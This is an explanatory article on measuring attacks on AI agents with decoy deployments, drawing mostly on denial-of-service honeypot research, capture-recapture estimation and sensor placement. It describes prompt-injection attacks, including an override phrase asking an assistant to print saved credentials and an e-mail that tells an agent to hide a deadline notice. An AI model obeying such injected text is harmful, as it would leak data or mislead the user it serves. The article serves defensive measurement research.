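# Using decoy deployments to measure real-world attacks on AI agents

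## What decoys are and which attacks on AI agents they could count

A honeypot is a decoy computer system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Its operator connects it to a network and records what attackers do when they find it. Researchers have used honeypots since about 2000 to study worms, password guessing and botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines that attack automatically. More recently, some have built decoys imitating servers that run language models, servers that offer tools to those models, and AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a shell, a browser or an e-mail account. They want to know how often people attack such agents in practice, how skilful the attacks are and how they change. The attack specific to language models is prompt injection, in which someone puts hostile instructions into text that a model reads.

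*A Survey on Honeypot Software and Data Analysis* (Nawrocki, Wählisch and colleagues, 2016) adopts Lance Spitzner's older definition, in which a honeypot's value lies in being probed, attacked or compromised. A honeypot has no legitimate traffic, so its operator can treat every connection as suspect, whereas a hostile connection to an ordinary mail server is hard to pick out from the legitimate traffic. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, used an early decoy that imitated a Windows machine infected by a trojan called sub7. The trojan left a network port open that other worms then used to get in, and the decoy caught one called W32/Leaves within minutes.

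Honeypots differ in how much they let a visitor do. A low-interaction honeypot imitates a few responses, such as enough of a remote-login service to complete a handshake and log the password the visitor tries. It is cheap to run and fairly safe, but its replies can differ from those of the real service, and an attacker who notices can leave. A high-interaction honeypot runs real software that an attacker can take over, so the operator can log which files the intruder opens and which commands they run next. It also needs far more upkeep, and an intruder may use it to attack somebody else. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a security vendor's account of its own decoy AI services, describes the same trade-off, in which a decoy can harm third parties if it permits too much and teach its operator almost nothing if it permits too little. Zenity spread its sensors (the individual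 decoys in its network) over several cloud providers and regions, partly to distinguish internet-wide scanning from attacks aimed at one target.

Canary tokens and network telescopes often come up alongside honeypots. A canary token is a fake credential or file that raises an alert when someone uses it. If an operator plants a different fake password in each of three mailboxes, the password an intruder later tries shows which mailbox leaked. A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that no machine uses, with equipment that records whatever arrives and never answers. *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners* (Anand, Dainotti and colleagues, 2023) used a telescope of about 500,000 addresses, and *Merit Network Telescope* (2025) covers two decades of telescope traffic. Telescopes cover many addresses over long periods, while a honeypot gives a detailed view of a few. A telescope is of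 little direct use for measuring prompt injection, because a visitor sends a prompt only after a connection opens and a telescope never opens one.

### Harmless visitors

Suspect traffic is not always hostile. *Attacker Profiling Through Analysis of Attack Patterns in Geographically Distributed Honeypots* (2023) defines every connection to a honeypot as an attack, but notes that companies, governments and universities also scan the internet, often without disclosing which addresses they scan from. The study gathered 8,508 addresses of known scanners to check how many it had counted as attackers. In *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026) ran 336 silent machines at five cloud providers for a little over two weeks in April 2025. They logged about 5.9 million connection attempts from well-known scanning services, including Shodan and Censys, which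 are search engines for internet-connected devices.

How much of the noise is benign depends on whether one counts packets or addresses. Anand and colleagues used a public list of scanners from 36 organisations that disclose their purpose. By their figures, these acknowledged scanners sent roughly 11 billion of the 18 billion packets that aggressive scanners sent through three core routers of one American network on 1 October 2022. But the great majority of aggressive scanners' addresses had no disclosed purpose. GreyNoise, a company that runs honeypots around the world, labels each visiting address benign, malicious or unknown, and a decoy operator also needs the "unknown" label.

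Cloud providers recycle addresses, so a new decoy also receives legitimate traffic meant for the previous tenant. Kempen and colleagues looked for this by tracking daily traffic, which fell from about 1,000 packets per address to under 800 during their measurement. That decline is consistent with old clients gradually ceasing to connect, but the evidence is indirect, and at one provider most of the decline came from a single network whose bursts of traffic stopped. If the decoy is a model server, a developer's program with an outdated address could send it innocent prompts for weeks.

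### An assistant that reads e-mail

Suppose a woman runs an assistant that reads her e-mail and can execute commands on her computer. The assistant is ordinary software built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on each output (for example, by calling a function), and feeds the result into the next prompt.

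She asks whether anything urgent has come in. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its inputs. In this case, the function fetches unread messages. The surrounding software runs the function, adds the messages to the prompt and runs the model again. The model may then answer her or produce another tool call, such as a shell command to save an attachment.

The mail function may come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to the protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application first asks each server for a list of its tools, with a name, a description and an input format for each. It merges these lists into one registry for the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the call to the right server and passes back the result. Some MCP servers run on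 the user's own machine and usually serve one application. Others run remotely and serve many, and a stranger scanning the internet can find only the remote ones. The protocol's specification lets models discover and invoke tools on their own. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. If the woman has turned confirmation off, only the model's own judgement can prevent text in its prompt from triggering a command on her computer.

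Now suppose she has left the assistant's chat page open to the internet without a password. A stranger finds it and tells the assistant to ignore all earlier instructions and print her saved credentials. This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker sends hostile instructions straight to the model, as if he were its user.

Instead of using the chat page, he could send her an e-mail containing instructions for the agent. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile instructions sit in content that the agent later reads. It works because the model receives its owner's request and the stranger's e-mail in the same stream of text, with no reliable marking of which parts are instructions and which are data. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea and distinguished active delivery, such as sending an e-mail, from passive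 delivery, such as putting text on a web page for a search engine or browser assistant to fetch. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, used an e-mail scenario in a contest. A user asks for urgent messages, and one item in the inbox, disguised as marketing, tells the agent to mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user doesn't see the notice and misses the deadline.

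### Attackers who come and instructions that wait

NIST ties each of the two kinds of injection to a capability. An attacker with "query access" can send input to the model, while one with "resource control" can change a document or web page that the model will take in. When counting attacks, this distinction matters more than any difference in wording or motive.

An attacker who relies on query access has to connect to the target machine. If that machine is a decoy, its log will record the time, the source address and the exact words sent. An attacker who relies on resource control can put text on a web page and never connect to any victim, so a decoy that only waits for connections will not record the text. Finding it requires visiting the page and reading it, as client honeypots do when they check pages for attacks.

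*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive and confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages. An exposed decoy would have logged none of these, because it doesn't go out and read web pages. Google's threat intelligence teams also searched the public web to find out whether attackers really use indirect injection. Such searches also pick up harmless material, since a tutorial or news article about prompt injection often contains the same phrases as an attack. Khodayari and colleagues discarded more than half of their 27,860 initial matches for this reason.

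E-mail is an intermediate case. It is sent to its target, so a decoy agent with a mailbox could receive an indirect injection without seeking out any content. But an attacker needs the address and a reason to write to it, and the operator has to supply both because the mailbox belongs to nobody.

An exposed AI decoy also records a lot of activity other than prompt injection. Zenity Labs reports that some visitors exploited flaws in the serving software within a day of the flaws being published, and that others tried to run their own agents on someone else's model server, a practice known as LLMjacking. A total of "attacks on AI" from a network of such decoys combines these with prompt injection attempts and doesn't show the proportion of each.

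### Frequency, sophistication and evolution

Frequency is a count divided by something, and both parts need a definition. Nawrocki and colleagues list several units in use, including source addresses per day and sessions. A session is everything one source sends within 24 hours, or until it has been silent for, say, 30 minutes. The chosen definition can greatly change the count. Using the largest network telescope available to researchers, Kempen and colleagues first classed a source as a scanner of many hosts if it contacted at least two addresses within a 15-minute window, and found over 1.2 million of them. When they raised the threshold to 25 addresses, the same traffic yielded about 47,000, though some of the excluded sources were reclassified as other types of scanner.

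An address doesn't correspond to one person either, because addresses change hands and one operator can use thousands. A more meaningful unit is the campaign, a set of events that an analyst attributes to one operator or one tool. Counts by page and by host can disagree, as they do for the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. One template, which asks the model to tell a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, which asks it to repeat a fixed string endlessly, appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. Overall, 54 templates account for 95% of the cases.

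Sessions on an exposed decoy are naturally counted per sensor-day, which is one decoy running for one day. If ten decoys record 1,000 sessions over 100 days, the rate is one session per sensor-day. Planted instructions are counted per page examined, so finding them on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion gives a rate of about eight per million. The owner of the e-mail assistant would want to know what share of the messages, pages and tool results reaching her agent carry hostile instructions. Neither rate gives her that share directly, because agents do not read pages at random and her inbox does not receive the same mail as a decoy's.

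Comparing how sophisticated attacks are requires a scale. It could be built from techniques that NIST catalogues: role-play, encodings such as Base64, text hidden in parts of a page that people do not see, injections that send the model to a second page for further instructions, attack strings optimised by an algorithm, and messages that make an e-mail assistant forward them to everyone in the contact list. Whoever builds the scale would still have to rank these techniques, and to decide whether to rank them by the attacker's effort, knowledge of the target or chance of success, since an attack can score high on one measure and low on another. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of planted instructions simply try to override the model's task, which is crude, yet about 70% are in parts of the page that a browser does not display, which takes at least a little thought.

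The decoy also limits how much of an attacker's skill can appear in the data. In Crescendo, a technique NIST describes, the attacker starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns based on the replies. A low-interaction decoy that gives every visitor the same canned answer would probably log only the first innocent question.

Evolution is change over time in either of the other two quantities, and measuring it requires sensors that stay comparable. Nawrocki and colleagues describe a ratio for spotting change, β = p / p̄, where p is the number of sources that show a given behaviour in the current interval and p̄ is the average over the earlier intervals in which it occurred. A value above 10 suggests a botnet wave or a fast worm, and a value above 3 suggests a slower one. But β also changes when the sensors do. The telescope at the University of California San Diego has shrunk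 to 63.56% of its original size because its owners have sold or reused addresses, so a fall in its raw counts need not mean fewer scanners. The honeypot study *Cloud Watching* (2023) kept its own honeypots at the same addresses over three years, but the GreyNoise honeypots it also used had changed addresses. With decoy agents, the model can change too. If the operator replaces it with one that refuses more requests, visitors get different replies and may behave differently, even if they are the same people with the same skills.

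### What laboratory tests and prize contests can show

Most of the evidence on prompt injection comes from researchers who write attacks and run them against their own copy of a system. Khodayari and colleagues observe that these tests show whether an injection can succeed, but not whether anyone deploys one. Zenity Labs similarly says that researchers have mainly been studying their own attacks.

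Prize contests bring in outsiders, but they still can't measure how often people attack deployed agents. Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week contest in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successful attacks on a deployed agent is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. A contest can estimate only that chance, because its number of attempts depends on the prize money, the duration and the participants' enthusiasm.

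Even the second factor depends on the contest's conditions. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their injection, knew exactly which action they had to trigger and could try again at once. A real attacker would have to discover much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, and state that they do not measure how often attacks happen in the real world. Even that bound may be too low. NIST warns that evaluations can underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would achieve, and the contest did not allow attacks that adapt over several turns.

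Success rates from a contest don't show which kind of attack succeeds more often outside it, because that also depends on how often attackers try each kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts. The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect injection and 5.7% for direct. If real attackers tried both about equally often, indirect injection would cause more successful attacks. But if they made a hundred direct attempts for every indirect one, direct injection would cause about 20 times as many successful attacks at the same rates.

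## Estimating unseen attacks with denial-of-service honeypots

Every network of decoys misses some attacks, so any figure for the total is an estimate. Researchers have estimated the total for one type of denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a machine with traffic until its real users cannot reach it. Their estimates are worth studying because they can be compared with other records, including leaked logs from websites that sold the attacks.

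### How a decoy records attacks on other people

An amplification attack exploits two weaknesses in basic internet protocols, according to APNIC's *Honeypot-based monitoring of amplification DDoS attacks* (2018). Nothing verifies the sender's address on a packet, so an attacker can use someone else's. And services that use UDP, a protocol without an opening handshake, answer a request without first confirming that the apparent sender made it.

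The attacker first scans the internet for amplifiers, which are servers that send long replies to short requests, and saves their addresses. To attack someone, he sends the amplifiers requests with the victim's address as the sender, and they all send their replies to the victim. *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks* (Thomas, Clayton and Beresford, 2017) cites earlier measurements in which replies from DNS servers, which look up domain names, were about 29 times as large as the requests, and replies from NTP servers, which set computers' clocks, were about 557 times as large. An attacker who sends 1 gigabit per second can therefore hit a victim with tens of gigabits per second.

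A decoy amplifier answers scans as a real server would, so attackers add it to their lists. When an attack starts, the decoy receives requests that give the victim's address as the sender's. Its log records the victim, the service used and how long the attack lasts, but doesn't identify the attacker. Unlike most honeypots, the decoy is recording attacks on other machines. Attackers usually spread their requests over many amplifiers, so several decoys may log the same attack, and the operator can match the records by the victim's address. The decoy must stop replying once the attack is under way, or it would add to the flood.

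### Two networks of decoy amplifiers

In *AmpPot*, Krämer, Krupp and colleagues (2015) ran 21 decoy amplifiers. Eleven, scattered across several countries, imitated nine services. Seven in Japan passed requests on to real servers, and another three in Japan answered almost anything with a large block of random bytes. The team counted an attack when at least 100 requests arrived under one sender address with no gap of an hour or more, and merged records from different decoys if the victim and the service matched. From January to May 2015 they counted 1,535,322 attacks. About 62% lasted less than 15 minutes, and 79% of victims were attacked only once.

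To find out whether 21 decoys were enough, the researchers added them one at a time and measured what share of each new decoy's attacks no earlier decoy had recorded. When this share levelled off, they called it convergence. The last four of the eleven imitating decoys added few new attacks, and the researchers concluded that they had enough decoys of each type to cover most attacks, though they gave no percentage. But the next decoys, which relayed requests to real servers, recorded many new attacks. The share had levelled off because the eleven similar decoys were attracting the same attackers and missing others.

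The team also compared its alerts with those of a large Japanese internet provider over four months in 2014. The decoys detected 75 potential attacks on the provider's networks, and the provider's system had detected 56 of them. This suggests that most of the decoys' alerts were real. To learn how many attacks the decoys had missed, the team would have had to look for the provider's alerts in the decoys' logs.

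Thomas and colleagues estimated that their honeypot network saw, on an average day, 96.6% of all amplification attacks that used NTP and 85.1% of those that used DNS, with two other common services in between. They operated a median of 65 sensors over 1,010 days from July 2014, running software named Hopscotch, and recorded 5.18 million attacks. They counted an attack when any one sensor received more than five packets, a much lower threshold than AmpPot's, and treated it as over after 15 minutes without packets.

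### Capture-recapture

These percentages come from capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. On a second visit she catches more fish and checks how many are marked. If few are, the lake must hold many fish she did not catch the first time.

With decoys, two groups of sensors take the place of the two fishing trips. Suppose an unknown number N of campaigns is under way. The first group of sensors sees n₁ of them, the second sees n₂, and m campaigns appear in both. If the groups are independent, the first group should catch the same share of the second group's campaigns as it catches of all campaigns:

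m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, which gives N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m.

In an invented example, the first group records 60 campaigns, the second records 50, and 20 appear in both. The first group therefore recorded 20 of the second group's 50 campaigns, or 40%. If it also recorded 40% of all campaigns, there were 60 / 0.4 = 150 in total. The two groups together recorded 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different campaigns, so an estimated 60 more went unseen.

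When the overlap is small, chance has a lopsided effect on this formula. An overlap of 15 instead of 20 would raise the estimate from 150 to 200, while an overlap of 25 would lower it only to 120. Chapman's correction reduces the resulting upward bias by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

In the example this gives 61 × 51 / 21 − 1, or about 147. It also gives an estimate when the groups share no campaigns, where the simple formula would divide by zero. Thomas and colleagues used the simple formula because they considered their samples large enough.

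They calculated the uncertainty by multiplying the estimate by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/m), which gives 150 ± 44 in the example. This range is wider than it needs to be because the formula treats the three counts as independent, even though all three include the shared campaigns. The usual standard error for Chapman's estimate would be about 20. Both figures cover only random sampling error, not any error that arises because the sensors do not behave like independent samples.

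Thomas and colleagues divided their sensors, as many as 87 on a single day, into two groups. They had also considered making an estimate for every pair of sensors and averaging the results, but this sometimes produced a total smaller than the number of attacks they had already observed. Sixteen of the sensors had neighbouring addresses, so an attacker who scanned addresses in order would find all of them or none. Splitting these between the groups would have inflated the overlap, so they put all sixteen in one group with a few other sensors, and the rest in the other.

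### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a closed population, in which both groups sample the same set of campaigns. Thomas and colleagues came close to meeting this assumption by collecting data from both groups at the same time and making a separate estimate for each day. If one group had collected data in March and the other in June, campaigns that ended in between could not have appeared in both, so the overlap would have been smaller and the estimate too high.

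The method also assumes that the analyst matches campaigns correctly. In the example, failing to match five of the 20 shared campaigns would raise the estimate to 200, and five false matches would lower it to 120. Amplification attacks are fairly easy to match because every decoy logs the same victim, service and time. Prompts sent to AI agents don't come with such identifying details, which would make the method harder to use for prompt injection.

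The remaining assumptions are that the two samples are independent and that every campaign has an equal chance of capture. Attackers' preferences tend to break both assumptions together. Suppose there are 200 campaigns. Half use long lists of amplifiers, and each group of sensors has a 50% chance of catching any one of these. The other half use short lists, and each group has a 10% chance of catching any one of them. On average, each group catches 50 + 10 = 60 campaigns, and 25 + 1 = 26 appear in both. The estimate is 60 × 60 / 26, or about 138, well below the true 200.

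This bias always goes in the same direction when both groups appeal to the same attackers. If campaign i has a chance pᵢ of appearing in each group, then n₁ and n₂ are each about the sum of the pᵢ, and m is about the sum of their squares. The estimate is then roughly

N × (mean of p)² / (mean of p²).

The mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so unequal chances of being caught can only lower the estimate. The estimate can be too high if the groups attract different attackers, for example because one imitates DNS servers and the other clock servers, which makes the overlap too small. In principle, both errors would disappear if just one of the groups caught every campaign with equal probability, but the operator does not control which amplifiers attackers pick.

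If there were another 1,000 campaigns whose operators never sent anything to a decoy, none of the three counts would change, so the estimate would stay at 138 while the true total would be 1,200. These operators may use old lists, prefer amplifiers with larger replies, or recognise and avoid decoys. Capture-recapture can estimate only how many campaigns the sensors missed by chance, because campaigns that had no chance of reaching a sensor don't affect the overlap.

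### A check against leaked logs

Thomas and colleagues tested their estimates against records from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Someone had hacked a large booter called Vdos and leaked its records, including a log of about a year of attacks starting in August 2015. The researchers also obtained a month of records from a smaller booter, CMDBooter. They checked whether their sensors had detected each attack in these records. The table also lists CharGen, which sends text for testing, and SSDP, which lets devices find each other. Attackers abuse both services.

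| Service abused | Estimated share of all attacks seen (mean) | Share of Vdos attacks seen | Share of CMDBooter attacks seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | 96.6% | 91.4% | 13.9% |
| CharGen | 95.8% | no data | 9.1% |
| SSDP | 90.6% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| DNS | 85.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

The estimate holds only for NTP attacks from Vdos. The sensors detected 10,800 of Vdos's DNS attacks and missed 469,000. That is about 1,300 DNS attacks a day from a single seller, roughly as many as the network recorded per day from all attackers over the whole study. The two counts are not fully comparable, because the Vdos log lists repeated attacks on one target separately, while the researchers sometimes combined them. Two booters are not a random sample of attackers, but a miss this large is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 85% coverage.

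The DNS average also omits many of the days that would have lowered it. The method gave no estimate on days when the two groups of sensors had too little data, and it produced a DNS estimate on only 727 days. Thomas and colleagues think the gaps were likely due to poor coverage. They also acknowledge that the method gives a robust estimate of what the sensors miss when attackers have found the sensors, but has nothing to extrapolate from when attackers ignore them.

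### How design changes which attacks are counted

Estimating what share of attacks a network records requires a definition of an attack. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review paper), Nawrocki, Kristoff and colleagues (2023) compared the rules that different honeypot projects use to identify attacks. They applied the rules to the same packets, collected from November 2021 to January 2022 by the Cambridge network that Thomas and colleagues had built.

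Applying the Cambridge rule to each sensor separately gave 30.3 million attack flows, which are runs of packets that pass the threshold. Pooling packets from all sensors and applying a rule from a follow-up study to AmpPot gave 4.4 million. The number of victims changed much less, from 644,000 to 549,000. However, a third project's rule, which required at least two sensors to detect an attack, cut the number of victims by 45%. Anyone comparing two honeypot networks would do better to compare victims than attack totals, or to apply the same rule to both datasets.

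Thresholds are also more likely to miss attacks through some services than through others. Nawrocki and colleagues modelled an attacker who wants to send 1 gigabit per second for five minutes and spreads the requests evenly across all available amplifiers. With LDAP, a directory service with about 8,000 open servers, each server would receive around 1,430 requests, enough for every project to count the attack. An equally strong attack through NTP, which had about 2.3 million open servers, would send only two requests to each, too few for any project to count it.

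A decoy can only attract attacks on the services it offers. The AmpPot decoys that replied with random bytes recorded about 9,600 attacks that abused TeamSpeak, a voice-chat service that the other decoys did not imitate. SISSDEN, a project that runs honeypots, added support for the database service Memcached soon after its weakness became public. In SISSDEN's *Amplification DDoS Attacks*, Memcached attacks appear only days after that change. A chart of attacks by service would show a sudden rise, but the new decoys account for part of it.

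Even a decoy for a well-known weakness may record mostly reconnaissance. Hájek (2026), in a bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology, ran a Memcached decoy on 16 addresses for 22 days. It received 4,261 packets from 465 sources, or about 12 packets per sensor-day. Most of the traffic was requests for the server's statistics, a form of reconnaissance.

### Comparing decoys with a defence company's alerts

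Nawrocki and colleagues also obtained attack alerts from a company with about 22% of the market for equipment that stops denial-of-service attacks. The equipment sits on the links between customers and the rest of the internet, so it can detect an attack whichever amplifiers the attacker uses. The Cambridge decoys had recorded at most 11% of the NTP attacks and 4% of the LDAP attacks in these alerts. Coverage barely improved even when the researchers loosened the threshold to count every packet as an attack, because for most of these victims no packet had reached the decoys.

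The decoys were also misleading about which services attackers prefer. DNS accounted for 60% of the company's alerts but only 4% of the attacks at the decoys, where NTP made up 60%. One explanation the researchers offer is that DNS amplifiers come and go quickly, so attackers keep scanning for new ones and can easily rotate between them. Another is that the size of a DNS reply depends mainly on which domain name the attacker asks about, so an attacker with a well-chosen name can use most DNS amplifiers and is less likely to pick a decoy.

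The same network looked nearly complete by the convergence test. Its ten best sensors saw 87% of the NTP victims that the whole network saw. The researchers then drew the sensors in random order 30,000 times, and the first twenty accounted for anywhere from 39% to 95% of the network's victims. Convergence therefore helps an operator decide whether more sensors of the same type are worth the money, but it is not evidence that the network sees most attacks.

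A network that records nearly all NTP attacks should record most of the attacks on any large set of victims, and by 2021 this one clearly did not. The 96.6% from 2017 may still have been right when Thomas and colleagues calculated it. The 11% comes from data at least four years newer, attackers may have changed their lists, and the company's customers may face a different mix of attacks.

### Do observatories at least agree about trends?

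*The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., 2024) uses ten data sets on denial-of-service attacks from 2019 to mid-2023. The data came from AmpPot, Hopscotch, two network telescopes, the defence companies Netscout and Akamai, and a European internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to each other. Telescopes can detect attacks that flood the victim directly using random sender addresses, because some of the victim's replies go to the telescope's unused addresses. They cannot detect amplification attacks.

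The researchers defined a target as one address under attack on one day. Hopscotch saw 57% of AmpPot's targets, and AmpPot saw 56% of Hopscotch's. By capture-recapture logic, those shares estimate each network's coverage of all amplification targets, and the two together would have seen about 81%. Netscout's alerts suggest much lower coverage. The two honeypot networks and the two telescopes together had seen 23% of the alerts Netscout used for comparison, which were of at least medium severity. The comparison is rough because the alerts include direct attacks, which decoy amplifiers cannot record and telescopes see only in part.

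Netscout's data also show that some attacks are more likely to be captured than others. Netscout confirmed between 2% and 6% of the targets recorded by each individual honeypot network or telescope, but 20% of the targets recorded by all four. Hiesgen and colleagues think that large attacks using several methods at once are more visible to every observer. When the same attacks are easier for every observer to detect, estimates based on the overlap between samples are too low.

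An incomplete network could still track changes over time if it always missed the same share of attacks. All five sources of data on amplification attacks showed a rise in 2020 and a fall in 2021, but their trends had little else in common. AmpPot recorded its highest peaks late in 2020, when Hopscotch's peaks were already declining. The statistically significant correlations between pairs of sources' weekly counts ranged from 0.17 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that the counts always rose and fell together. Hopscotch's counts did not correlate significantly with Netscout's or Akamai's.

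Agreement between two honeypot networks can also mislead. Both recorded a spike in mid-2022 that did not appear in data from the companies or the exchange. Hiesgen and colleagues trace it to attacks on Brazilian internet providers, in which attackers targeted many address blocks belonging to the same provider. The researchers had processed both networks' data with the same software, which merged attacks within a block but not across blocks, so in both datasets it counted one large attack as many.

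These disagreements make it hard to judge whether countermeasures work. Netscout reported that amplification attacks fell by 17% in 2022 and credited a campaign to get network operators to block packets with forged sender addresses. Of 24 industry reports that Hiesgen and colleagues reviewed, mostly covering 2022, three described a decline in such attacks and two described an increase. Attack counts in the researchers' own sources fell by varying amounts between 2021 and 2022, which is consistent with Netscout's explanation but doesn't confirm it. In 2023, counts rose again at AmpPot, Netscout, Akamai and the exchange, while Hopscotch recorded only a short peak early in the year. Someone relying on Hopscotch alone could have concluded that the campaign had a lasting effect.

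## How a sensor's location and visibility change what it records

Capture-recapture cannot count attackers who have no chance of reaching a sensor. That chance depends on how attackers choose targets, and few try every address on the internet. Some scan only the large cloud providers, and others take a list of targets from a search engine instead of scanning. Two teams measured the effect of these choices by running sensors in different places at the same time and comparing the visitors.

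*Cloud Watching*, by Izhikevich and colleagues, compared a week of traffic from July 2021 at honeypots on five cloud providers' networks in 23 countries, honeypots on the educational networks of Stanford University and Merit, and ORION, Merit's telescope of 475,000 unused addresses. The researchers repeated the comparisons with data from 2020 or 2022 and found broadly the same patterns. They counted visitors as attackers only if those visitors tried to log in, bypass a login or change something on the machine. By that definition, three-quarters of the messages that reached the decoy web servers were not attacks.

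For *DSCOPE*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel rented addresses from Amazon's cloud, AWS, for ten minutes at a time. For a week in October 2022, they used 750 new addresses a day in each of 16 regions, or 84,000 in all, for about $70. Each machine accepted connections to any service, recorded what the visitor sent and never replied to it. The researchers compared the results with ORION's records for the same week.

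### Networks

Unused addresses attract different visitors than cloud addresses do. In *Cloud Watching*, only 13% of the source addresses that tried SSH, the usual remote-login service, on the cloud sensors also tried it anywhere on ORION, a block of unused addresses. ORION has about a thousand times as many addresses as the 440 cloud sensors, so chance is unlikely to explain why so few sources appeared there. For Telnet, an older login service, the figure was 91%. Botnets do much of the scanning for Telnet, and historically they have not avoided unused addresses.

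The DSCOPE results support the same conclusion. In an average ten-minute window, 69 source addresses contacted each cloud address, compared with 40 for each ORION address. Pauley and colleagues then estimated how many sources would have contacted DSCOPE but not ORION if every source chose targets at random. Over the week, ORION accumulated 80 million address-hours and DSCOPE 14,000, so a random scanner that made only one contact would have had about a 1 in 5,700 chance of reaching DSCOPE. By this reasoning, about 162 of the sources in the data should have contacted only DSCOPE, but 73,000 did, 450 times as many.

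Some of these visitors were probably trying to reach an address's previous tenant. When the team removed all traffic from inside AWS, and every source that had contacted only one DSCOPE address and never ORION, the excess fell from 450 times to 125 times. That filter also removes some real scanners, so the team places the true figure between the two. But location may not account for the whole excess, because DSCOPE also accepts connections, while ORION never answers.

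Kempen and colleagues found that only 0.6% of 941,000 scanners appeared at both of their conventional telescopes and on their cloud machines. This percentage understates the overlap because one telescope had over 10 million addresses and supplied most of the scanners. Of the roughly 18,400 scanners that the cloud machines detected, about a third also appeared at both telescopes, and slightly more than a third appeared at neither.

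It is less clear how much the choice of cloud provider matters. Izhikevich and colleagues found only small differences between providers within the same city or state, but Kempen and colleagues found that provider mattered more than geography. They measured overlap as the number of source addresses both sensors recorded, divided by the number that at least one recorded. Sensors on Google's cloud in Frankfurt overlapped 49% with those on Google's cloud in Tel Aviv, but only 30% with AWS's and 25% with Microsoft's in Frankfurt. The average difference was smaller, with 35% overlap for the same provider in different regions and 29% for different providers in the same region.

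The two studies may disagree largely because they measured different things. *Cloud Watching* compared the three busiest source networks and the most common messages, mostly for a few popular services, while Kempen and colleagues compared every source address for every service. They could both be right if a few large scanning operations dominate the traffic everywhere while thousands of smaller ones favour one provider.

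### Regions and individual addresses

Region seems to affect what attackers send more than how much they send. *Cloud Watching* reports no significant difference in the median volume of scanning within or between continents, and the average source count in each of DSCOPE's 16 regions was within about 10% of the overall mean. But web requests differed significantly between 80% of pairs of regions in Asia and the Pacific, compared with about half of pairs within the United States or within Europe. The most common Telnet usernames were "root", "admin" and "support" at most sensors, but "mother" and "e8ehome" at AWS's Australian sensors. The Mirai botnet often uses "e8ehome" against Huawei devices.

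A campaign aimed at one country can be almost invisible elsewhere. *Split Skies* (Kempen, Schumann and Holz, 2026) ran 14 silent machines on the Chinese cloud provider Tencent and 14 on the American provider DigitalOcean for 20 days in 2025. One hosting company's network sent them 502,000 packets, mostly within four days. About 481,000 went to the seven Tencent machines in mainland China, and only 2,590 to the seven in Jakarta, Singapore and Bangkok. The team had first tried Alibaba, the largest cloud provider in the region, but Alibaba flagged their new account as suspicious and decided from their bank statements that they had insufficient funds. Researchers therefore tend to place sensors with providers that will open an account for a foreign university.

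Even identical decoys with the same provider in the same region can attract very different traffic. In *Cloud Watching*, the most-tried SSH usernames differed significantly among neighbouring decoys in 55% of the groups tested. One of four identical decoys in Singapore was contacted by about a thousand times as many addresses from one internet provider as the others were. The digits of an address can also matter. On seven of the ten most consistently targeted ports, scanners were 3.5 times less likely to try telescope addresses ending in .255, which networks often reserve for broadcasting to every machine.

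An operator with one sensor per region could easily mistake the quirks of individual sensors for regional differences. AI decoys show similar variation. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy model servers, two in a cloud and two at a university, and 65% of the source addresses contacted only one of the four.

### Ports and protocols

A port is a numbered channel on which a machine offers a service. Web servers normally use port 80, and SSH uses port 22. In the *Attacker Profiling* study of distributed honeypots, 89% of attackers attacked only one port. A decoy that leaves a port closed will therefore miss most of the people who attack that port, because they are unlikely to try another.

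A honeypot may not record a scanner properly even when the port is open, because scanners do not always use the protocol (the set of rules two programs follow to communicate) that normally goes with that port. In *Cloud Watching*, at least 15% of the scanners that contacted the two main web ports did not use the ordinary web protocol. Many honeypots support only the expected protocol on each port, so they record such a scanner as a failed connection or not at all. The true share may be higher, because the decoys in this test waited for the visitor to send the first message. In some protocols the server sends it, so a scanner looking for one of those would have sent nothing.

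Search engines that list exposed devices probe some decoys far more than others. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) describes a year of probes by four such engines at 28 decoys in Tokyo, Singapore, Beijing and Shenzhen. The 20 decoy web servers received an average of about 349,000 requests each, compared with about 87,000 for each of the four decoys with popular ports open and about 8,000 for each of the four with every port closed.

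### Listing in search engines

An attacker can use Shodan or Censys to look up every machine running a particular program instead of scanning for them. Izhikevich and colleagues used 33 addresses at Stanford to test how much being listed affects the attacks a machine receives. They avoided cloud addresses because they could not know what previous tenants had run there.

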